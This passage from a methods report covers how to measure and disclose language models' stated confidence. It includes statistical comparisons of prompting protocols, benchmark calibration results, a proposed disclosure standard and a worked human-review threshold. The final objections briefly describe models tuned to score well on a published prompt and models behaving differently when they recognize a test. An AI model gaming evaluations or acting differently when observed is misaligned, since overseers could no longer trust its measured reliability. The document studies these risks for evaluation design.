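The interval also accounts for the 400 questions being a sample from a wider set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about these 400 questions can use a narrower interval that covers just the variation between runs. Neither interval covers other protocols, so a third wording could easily shift confidence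 by 15 points.

### What to compare

An average drop of 8 points could mean that every report fell by 8, or that some fell by 40 while others rose, so several outcomes are worth comparing.

| Outcome | Comparison | Common source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Average difference, and average size of the differences | Reports stuck at the top of the scale |
| Ranking of answers | Difference in AUROC | Ties, or too few wrong answers |
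| Calibration | Difference in ECE and Brier score | Wrong answer keys, or the number of bins |
| Decisions | Share crossing the threshold in each direction | Crossings caused by noise |
| Ranking of models | Whether the order of the models changes | Too few protocols |

The results can differ between outcomes. An exact 8-point drop on every answer would change calibration and some decisions but leave AUROC the same.

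When nearly all of a model's reports are high, the choice of protocol can seem not to matter. In Cacioli's experiment, on average, 91.7% of the reported percentages were 95 or higher. A model that always writes 95 will appear stable under any paraphrase, though its reports are useless for choosing between answers. A model that writes 95 almost every time can still have an AUROC above 0.5, because its few lower reports determine the ranking. Cacioli therefore screens the data first, rejecting sets of reports with fewer than three distinct values or with more than 95% on one side of the 50% mark. The second rule suits these models, which got many questions wrong, but it would also reject honest reports from a model that was sure of nearly every answer and right.

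Ties in confidence need a rule that treats both protocols alike. Merdjanovska and colleagues showed that how ties are handled could move a method from first place to last. When computing the error rate among the most confident answers, Meyer and colleagues averaged over every possible order of tied answers so that the order of the data file couldn't affect the result.

Errors in the answer key don't affect the shift in confidence, but they can change which protocol looks better calibrated. Suppose 84% of the 400 answers are right, but the key wrongly rejects 16 of the right ones, so measured accuracy is 80%. Protocol B's average confidence of 80 then matches measured accuracy, while A's average of 88 looks 8 points too high. With a correct key, A would be 4 points too high and B 4 points too low. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that new benchmarks often inherit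 such errors from older ones, and that some questions have no single best answer.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong biases measured accuracy upward, because it misses any wrong answers that were marked right. When Meyer and colleagues did this, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for one model and from 88% to 91.9% for the other. A fairer audit would also recheck a sample of the answers marked right, and would hide the model's confidence from the checkers.

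Chance alone also keeps ECE above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model spreads 400 reports evenly over ten bins, with accuracy of roughly 80% in each. With 40 answers per bin, the measured accuracy will typically miss the true figure by about 5 points, so the model's ECE will be about 0.05. If all 400 reports fell into one bin, the expected ECE would be only about 0.016. A protocol that makes a model repeat one number can therefore produce a lower ECE without improving calibration. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias becomes negligible when there are few bins relative to the amount of data. Using bins with equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths also reduces the bias, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020).

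ECE and AUROC are not averages of one number per question, so the simple standard error doesn't apply to them. The evaluator can instead use a paired bootstrap, which draws 400 questions at random with replacement, keeps both protocols' reports for each, recalculates the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. When Meyer and colleagues used this method to test whether combining two confidence signals improved DeepSeek Flash's AUROC, the interval for the change ran from −0.029 to 0.086. There were only nine wrong answers, too few to tell whether combining the signals lowered AUROC slightly or raised it substantially.

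### Splitting the variation into parts

Two protocols can show that wording or format matters, but not how well a report from one protocol represents the reports that other reasonable protocols would have produced. Generalizability theory addresses that question. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), for cases such as essays whose marks depend on the student, the examiner and the occasion. For confidence reports, the score for item $i$ under protocol $p$ on run $r$ is:

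$$X_{ipr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_p + \nu_{ip} + \varepsilon_{ipr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and each other term has its own variance. The table gives hypothetical values, in squared percentage points.

| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Item, $\sigma_i^2$ | 225 | Some answers get higher confidence than others, averaged over protocols |
| Protocol, $\sigma_p^2$ | 16 | Some protocols produce higher numbers across the board |
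| Item by protocol, $\sigma_{ip}^2$ | 100 | A change of protocol moves some answers more than others, or in the opposite direction |
| Residual, $\sigma_e^2$ | 59 | The same answer gets a different number when the evaluator repeats the request |

Absolute reliability is the share of the variance in the final scores that comes from real differences between items. With $n_p$ protocols and $n_r$ runs of each, it is:

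$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ip}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_p n_r}}$$

One run of one protocol gives 225/400, or about 0.56. Averaging four protocols, with one run each, divides the other three variances by four and gives 225/268.75, or about 0.84. Running one protocol four times takes the same number of runs but gives only 0.63, because repeats reduce only the residual variance. Unlimited repeats of one protocol would raise the figure only to 0.66. If only the ranking of answers matters, the evaluator can leave out $\sigma_p^2$, because a protocol's overall effect shifts every answer equally. The figures for one and four protocols are then 0.59 and 0.85.

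The evaluator still needs repeats to estimate the variances. With one report per question and protocol, the evaluator can't tell whether an unusually low number reflects that combination or just that run, and sees only the sum of the interaction and residual variances, 159. Two runs of the same combination differ only by the residual, so the variance of their difference, 118, is twice the residual variance. The residual variance is therefore 59, which leaves 100 for the interaction.

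Consistency between runs alone can be misleading. In this example, two runs of the same protocol would correlate at (225 + 100)/384, or 0.85, because the interaction repeats in every run. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs*, shows the same problem with simulated ratings of language learners' writing. Agreement between runs was 0.91 to 0.94, but absolute reliability was 0.67 once prompts and models counted as sources of error.

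The variance estimates are uncertain when the evaluator has tried only a few protocols. In Kishore's simulation with four prompts, the estimated prompt variance was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. Messing suggests running a small pilot with all the features that might vary, and using its variances to decide whether more questions, prompts or repeats would help most. The answer differs between tasks, so an evaluator shouldn't use variances from another study. In Messing's data, the largest source of variance was the choice of AI grader on a safety benchmark, but differences between questions on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

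High reliability also doesn't mean that the reported confidence is accurate. If a model reports more confidence in long answers under every protocol, that tendency becomes part of the item variance and raises $\Phi$. Detecting it requires comparing the reported confidence with graded answers.

When the aim is to rank models, the source of error that matters most is the interaction between model and protocol, $\sigma_{mp}^2$. More questions don't reduce it. Even with unlimited questions and $n_p$ protocols, the smallest difference between two models that the evaluator could reliably detect is about:

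$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\,\sigma_{mp}^2}{n_p}}$$

If $\sigma_{mp}$ is 3 points of average confidence, a study that uses one protocol can't detect differences smaller than 8.3 points. Using four protocols lowers this limit to 4.2 points. Anand derived the limit for AI graders, using 350,000 of their judgments. On MT-Bench, a test of chat models, a single grader could not reach a reliability of 0.8, no matter how many questions were used.

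### When to average over protocols

Averaging makes sense when the protocols ask the same question about the same event and the evaluator has no reason to prefer one. It also has a mathematical advantage. If $c_p$ is the confidence in an answer under protocol $p$, $\bar{c}$ is the average over $P$ protocols, and $o$ is the outcome, then:

$$(\bar{c}-o)^2 = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p (c_p-o)^2 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_p (c_p-\bar{c})^2$$

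The last term can't be negative, so the averaged report's Brier score is never worse than the protocols' average score. If an answer is right and two protocols report 0.9 and 0.7, their squared errors average 0.05, while the mean report of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04. The best single protocol may still do better, as the one reporting 0.9 does here with a squared error of 0.01.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) recommends averaging numerical scores over prompts with similar meanings, which reduces the risk of relying on an unlucky prompt. In its most extreme case, Llama 4 Scout, the correlation used to judge the scores was 0.027 without this averaging and 0.446 with it. Those scores were for research quality, so the gain for confidence reports could be different.

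Researchers disagree about which prompts count as versions of the same question. Kishore varies the output format, while Messing holds it constant. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt that imitates document retrieval as samples from the same set of strategies. Messing would keep direct and step-by-step prompts separate, because reasoning may change what the test measures.

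Messing's stricter rule is safer for confidence reports. In the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, confidence given as a number barely agreed with confidence given as a label, so averaging the two would mix different measures. Confidence reported before answering also refers to a different event from confidence reported afterward, so no single outcome could show whether their average was right. Averaging makes much more sense across paraphrases of one request for the probability that a stored answer is correct.

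A faulty protocol should not go into the average. Messing excluded one of five prompts for the knowledge test because it left out the instruction to reply with a letter, and the output limit cut off many of the replies. If Messing had counted those replies as wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. An evaluator who saw only the higher figure might mistake the effect of one faulty prompt for extreme sensitivity to wording.

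Averaging is also the wrong choice when a product will use one fixed protocol. If a medical assistant always asks for confidence in the same words, its users will see the errors of that wording, not the average error over ten wordings. The evaluator should test that protocol on its own and use the others only to find a better one.

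## Setting standards for safety evaluations

Some widely used evaluations ask a model to state its confidence as a number, while others count how often it declines to answer. Readers who want to compare two models, or to rely on a developer's claim that a model reports its uncertainty accurately, need to know which method produced the result.

### Current practice

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects. The prompt tells the model to write an explanation, then an answer, then its confidence from 0% to 100%. The paper includes the full prompt, along with the grading instructions, model versions and temperatures, so other evaluators can repeat the test. It uses only this method of asking for confidence.

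The exam's calibration error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Model B from the first section has an ECE of 0.26 but an RMS error of 0.41, so the two measures are not interchangeable. RMS error also depends on how replies without a confidence score are treated. The AI grader records their confidence as 100. Suppose an otherwise perfectly calibrated model leaves out the score on 10% of questions and gets all of those wrong. If those replies fill a bin of their own, the model's RMS error is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%.

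In early 2025, eight models answered between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions correctly, with RMS calibration errors of 73% to 89%. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy and the highest error. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the RMS error and, because no gap exceeds 1, at least the square of that error. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was therefore between about 82% and 92%. The paraphrases that Meyer and colleagues tested on newer models changed confidence by less than 9 percentage points, so rewording the request would probably not have changed the conclusion that the eight models were poorly calibrated.

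The ranking of the models is less certain. On the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an error of 84% and o1 had 83%, but dropping the image questions reversed their order, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 83% and o1 at 84%.

The exam also shows models at their worst, because its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. This filter favored questions with faulty answer keys, since a model that answered one correctly would have been marked wrong. In the makers' final audit, experts disagreed with the answers to an estimated 15.4% of the public questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and tested newer models. On the revised questions, calibration error fell from 63% to 28% for GPT-5.2 and from 70% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so much of their apparent overconfidence on those questions came from errors in the test.

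Even with a perfect answer key, calibration error doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error, if it reported 0% confidence each time. A model that was always right but always reported 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores confidence with the Brier score instead, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of 15 models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester with only 70.5% accuracy scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence each time. On questions nobody could know the answer to, models tended to report 25%, the test's "I don't know" level, even though they were right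 far more often than that. They may have taken that number from the scale, as German viewers did with the television scales.

Other evaluations score the decision to answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions scored on an index from −100 to 100 that penalizes wrong answers and rewards abstaining when unsure. A model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. On Anthropic's internal test 100Q-Hard, the model was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong and a net score of 33.1.

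Like the penalties described earlier, a net score implies a confidence threshold, here 50%. A model that answered only when it was at least 80% sure would lose an average of 0.2 points each time it withheld an answer it was 60% sure of. This could lower the model's ranking even though it might suit a hospital better.

The hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis publishes can mislead in another way. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including refusals. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 refusals has a rate of 80%. A model with 20 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 40 refusals has a rate of 50%, despite giving five times as many wrong answers.

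Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The model could produce this pattern by guessing more often, even if it knew no more than Mythos 5. To distinguish more guessing from more knowledge, an evaluator would need each model's confidence in each answer, or its results under several different penalties for wrong answers.

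In the same document, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents. That wording alone doesn't show how far the estimated probability moved. Developers who ask models for calibrated numbers could also ask their own experts for them.

### Disclosure in polling

The American Association for Public Opinion Research relies mainly on disclosure. Its code requires pollsters to publish the exact wording and presentation of the questions behind a result, along with any earlier material that could reasonably be expected to influence the answers. They must also say who paid for the poll, how they chose the sample, and when and how they collected the answers. The association's Transparency Initiative recognizes organizations that commit to routine disclosure, but it does not certify that their methods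 are good.

For a language model, the earlier material is the whole context, including whatever marks the answer as part of the model's turn or the user's. Disclosing all this lets another evaluator repeat the test, but it does not show how much those choices affected the result. For example, full disclosure of one half of Gallup's 1997 poll would not have revealed the effect of question order.

### Structured expert elicitation

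Risk analysts have gone further than pollsters by standardizing the procedure for questioning experts. In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts first answer alone. They then see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates.

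Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish. Of 76 participants, 58 completed both rounds. They used the four-step question to give ranges, which the researchers rescaled to 80% confidence. For the 13 of 14 quantities that could be checked, the typical group's ranges contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, a gain of about one more quantity out of the 13.

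Some of the improvement came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, realized the mistake during the discussion and changed the figure to 0.6, much closer to the true value of 0.14. Two of the 14 questions also turned out to be ambiguous, although the agencies that collected the data had checked the wording beforehand.

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) describes six workshops that involved 123 experts and used a similar procedure. Average accuracy improved in all six. Neither study included a group that simply answered twice, so part of the gain may have come from reconsidering the question. In the workshops, experts' standing among their colleagues did not correlate significantly with their accuracy in any group. Evaluators should be equally reluctant to assume that a model reports its confidence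 well because it has a good reputation or was accurate on other tests.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also starts with private judgments, but its facilitator then helps the group agree on one probability distribution. The experts aim for what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. SHELF provides templates for recording the evidence and the reasoning behind each judgment. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance covers the Sheffield method, a Delphi method based on anonymous rounds, and Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. The guidance also assigns defining the problem and running the elicitation to different people.

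Several of these practices would suit language models. An evaluator can test the confidence question for ambiguity, include questions with known answers, keep a full record, and have someone without a stake in the result choose the protocol. Group discussion is riskier to copy. Gemma 3 12B overreacted when another model disagreed with it, so showing a model other estimates might add a new bias. Averaging over protocols does not replace a group of experts, because every report still comes from the same model.

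### A proposed standard

The standard proposed below combines disclosure practices from polling with the experimental findings on models. It has three tiers, each adding to the one before. The first applies to any report that includes a confidence or abstention result.

| Every report discloses | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| When the model gave its confidence, and whether it had reasoned or answered first | Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC in mathematics was 0.50 before answering and 0.79 afterwards |
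| Everything the model read, including whose turn held the answer | Six open models expressed 0.27 more confidence, in words, when the answer was in their own turn |
| The exact request, scale and example scores | Equivalent requests moved 4% to 9% of answers across a 0.8 threshold |
| Model version, test dates, sampling settings and number of runs | About 24% of GPT-4o mini's runs gave distinct outputs for an identical prompt at temperature zero |
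| How the evaluator treated replies without a usable number | Recording them as 100 can create a large calibration error by itself |
| The grading rule and known faults in the answer key | Corrected questions cut GPT-5.2's calibration error from 63% to 28% |
| Accuracy, calibration with its formula, and a ranking measure | A model that always reports 70% can have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5 |
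| How many protocols the evaluator tried, and why they published this one | In the earlier hypothetical example, picking the lowest of ten results cut average confidence by 6 points |

Reports that compare stated confidence with token confidence should also follow Kim and Kang's checklist. Publishing the confidence and grade for every question would let readers calculate measures that the evaluator left out. If the questions contain dangerous information, the evaluator can withhold the questions and still publish the wording used to ask for confidence.

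The second tier applies when a report compares two models, or two versions of one model.

| A comparison holds fixed | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Questions, answer key and grader | Moving from the original exam to the verified one cut three models' calibration errors by 9 or 10 points |
| Timing, context, wording and format | With hedged prose, Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher AUROC than GPT-5 (0.82 against 0.53), but with numbers it had a lower one (0.49 against 0.72) |
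| Sampling settings, with any mismatch stated | The makers of *Humanity's Last Exam* ran most models at temperature 0, but o1 and o3-mini ran only at 1 |

A fixed protocol makes the comparison consistent, but it can still favor one model. If the rules had allowed only hedged prose, Claude Sonnet 4 would have won fairly, but the result would have been misleading. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison under at least one other suitable protocol before calling either model better in general. The evaluator should also report both models' accuracy, because Kim and Kang found that which signal had the lower ECE depended on how many answers were right.

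The third tier is for decisions that depend on a threshold, such as whether to show an answer without review. An average can hide the cases that matter for these decisions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for stricter scoring. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to succeed on every run of every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%.

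Four runs of four variants make 16 tries per family. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each try, it would complete only about 61% of families without a mistake. The actual share is much higher, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in certain families that a developer could examine. The result probably overstates how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because each family was built from a prompt that at least one model had failed.

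Confidence reports need a different version of this rule. An evaluator can require the decisions to meet a safety limit under every protocol tested, but can't require every report to be right, because there is no single correct confidence number for an answer.

| A threshold decision also tests | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| The prompt that the system will use | Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted in one context failed in another |
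| Several equivalent protocols, chosen in advance | On a science test, *Measured or Real?* (2026) found that one prompt configuration measured the difficulty of questions with a reliability of at most 0.65 |
| The worst result beside the average | Kelly and colleagues found 96% to 98% on single tries but 85.8% when they required consistency |
| Decisions changed by a new protocol, compared with those changed by a repeat | Some of Claude Sonnet 5's shifts between wordings may have been ordinary variation between runs |
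| The threshold on graded questions that played no part in choosing it | Labels fitted to graded answers look well calibrated on those same answers |

Adding protocols can worsen an evaluation's worst result but cannot improve it. A developer who tried three protocols would therefore tend to look safer than one who tried ten, so reports should state how many protocols the evaluator used and compare worst results only across the same set of protocols.

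### Applying it to deferral below 80%

Suppose a system sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever the model's stated confidence is below 80%. This threshold makes sense if a wrong answer costs five times as much as a review and the reviewer catches every error. If a review costs 1, showing an answer without review costs $5(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right. This is less than 1 exactly when $p$ is above 0.8.

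The evaluator stores the model's answers to 1,000 questions, of which 850 are right. Before the test, the operator decides that at most 7% of the answers shown without review may be wrong. The results below are hypothetical.

| Protocol | Sent to a person | Wrong answers shown | Share of shown answers that are wrong | Decisions changed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product's prompt | 200 | 48 | 6.0% | | 440 |
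| Same prompt, repeated | 198 | 49 | 6.1% | 30 | 443 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 220 | 45 | 5.8% | 50 | 445 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 140 | 70 | 8.1% | 84 | 490 |
| Reversed framing | 260 | 37 | 5.0% | 90 | 445 |

Reversed framing changes the most decisions but barely raises the cost, because the extra reviews catch more errors. Paraphrase 2 changes slightly fewer decisions but breaks the safety limit. The number of changed decisions therefore measures how unstable the system is, but judging whether that instability does harm requires the error rate and the cost.

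The product's own prompt appears to pass, but 48 errors among 800 answers give a 95% interval of about 4.4% to 7.6%, so the operator can't yet be confident that the true error rate is below the 7% limit. If the true rate is 6%, the evaluator would need about 2,700 questions to bring the top of the interval under the limit. Alternatively, the operator could raise the threshold and test it on new questions, but this would send more answers to people.

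Even if the product never uses paraphrase 2, its result shows that a small edit to the prompt could raise the error rate above the limit, so the operator should repeat the test after any edit or change of model. An operator who expects frequent edits could instead raise the threshold until all the protocols pass.

The rule must also specify how to handle a reply of exactly 80%. Models often give multiples of five, so many replies may be exactly 80%, and changing "below 80" to "80 or below" could redirect all of them. Deferral also needs a second safeguard, because some of the confident fabrications that Kale found would probably pass the threshold.

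The first tier would have the operator publish the prompt, the rule for ties and missing numbers, and the grading method along with these results. The second would have the operator test a new version of the model on the same questions, with the same protocols, before it replaced the old one. The operator could then say that about 6% of unreviewed answers were wrong with this prompt on questions of this kind, which is more useful than a claim that the model knows when to ask for help.

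### Objections

Each additional protocol costs less to test than the first, because the evaluator generates each answer only once. If every further confidence request costs about as much as a before-answer report, Kale's cost estimates imply that testing five protocols costs about 2.7 times as much as testing one. For long tasks, the added cost could be a smaller share of the total if the evaluator can ask about the result without making the model reread its whole record.

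The number of protocols can depend on the model. By the reliability formula given earlier, averaging over four configurations would raise a model's reliability from 0.65, the highest single-configuration figure in *Measured or Real?*, to 0.88. A model at 0.15 would need 32 configurations to reach 0.85. That study measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so an evaluator would need a pilot to find the equivalent figures for confidence. The extra work is a poor reason to omit the first tier, since the evaluator already has nearly all the information it requires.

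A new standard could also make older results harder to use, because developers have years of scores obtained with particular prompts, and scores from a new prompt wouldn't be directly comparable. The evaluator can keep the old protocol as one of several and run at least one model under both the old and the new. Pollsters use split ballots for the same purpose when they update a question. Keeping a flawed method unchanged doesn't guarantee comparability anyway. GPT-5.2's calibration error was 45% on the original exam and 36% on the verified version, so readers already need to know which version a report used.

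A more serious worry is that developers will train models to do well on the standard prompt. Finlay and colleagues showed that training can bring a model's ECE down to about 0.02 on one kind of problem in one format. A developer could do this for a published prompt and leave the model's confidence much less well calibrated under other prompts. Benchmark makers face the same problem with questions, so they keep some private. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of their prompts. When Artificial Analysis launched a new version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on its public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by an average of only 0.2 points. If the public scores later rise above the private ones, that will be a warning that models have learned the public questions.

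Evaluators could likewise use one public wording and several private ones when they ask a model for its confidence. Keeping a wording private conflicts with full disclosure, but only until it is retired, when the evaluator can publish it. An outside auditor can inspect it before then.

Another objection is that results from test prompts are a poor guide to products, which have their own instructions, documents and conversation histories. The third tier deals with this where the product already exists, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't test every product built on it. The best the developer can do is publish the range of results over several protocols and supply the graded questions, so that each operator can repeat the test with its own prompt and choose its own threshold.

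Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found this model mentioned being evaluated more often than other recent models did, although data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such results alongside findings about evaluation awareness. A standard confidence request could make the problem worse by giving every test a recognizable form. Salecha and colleagues found that models recognized personality tests in a similar way.

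More paraphrases won't help if the model recognizes all of them as tests. An evaluator can ask about the same stored answers once in exam style and once inside a realistic product conversation. A difference larger than the variation between repeats would show that the setting matters, but similar results wouldn't rule out that the model recognized both settings as tests. Results from actual use are better evidence. In the deferral system, reviewers normally see only the answers the model marked as uncertain, so the operator would also have to send them a random sample of the confident ones.
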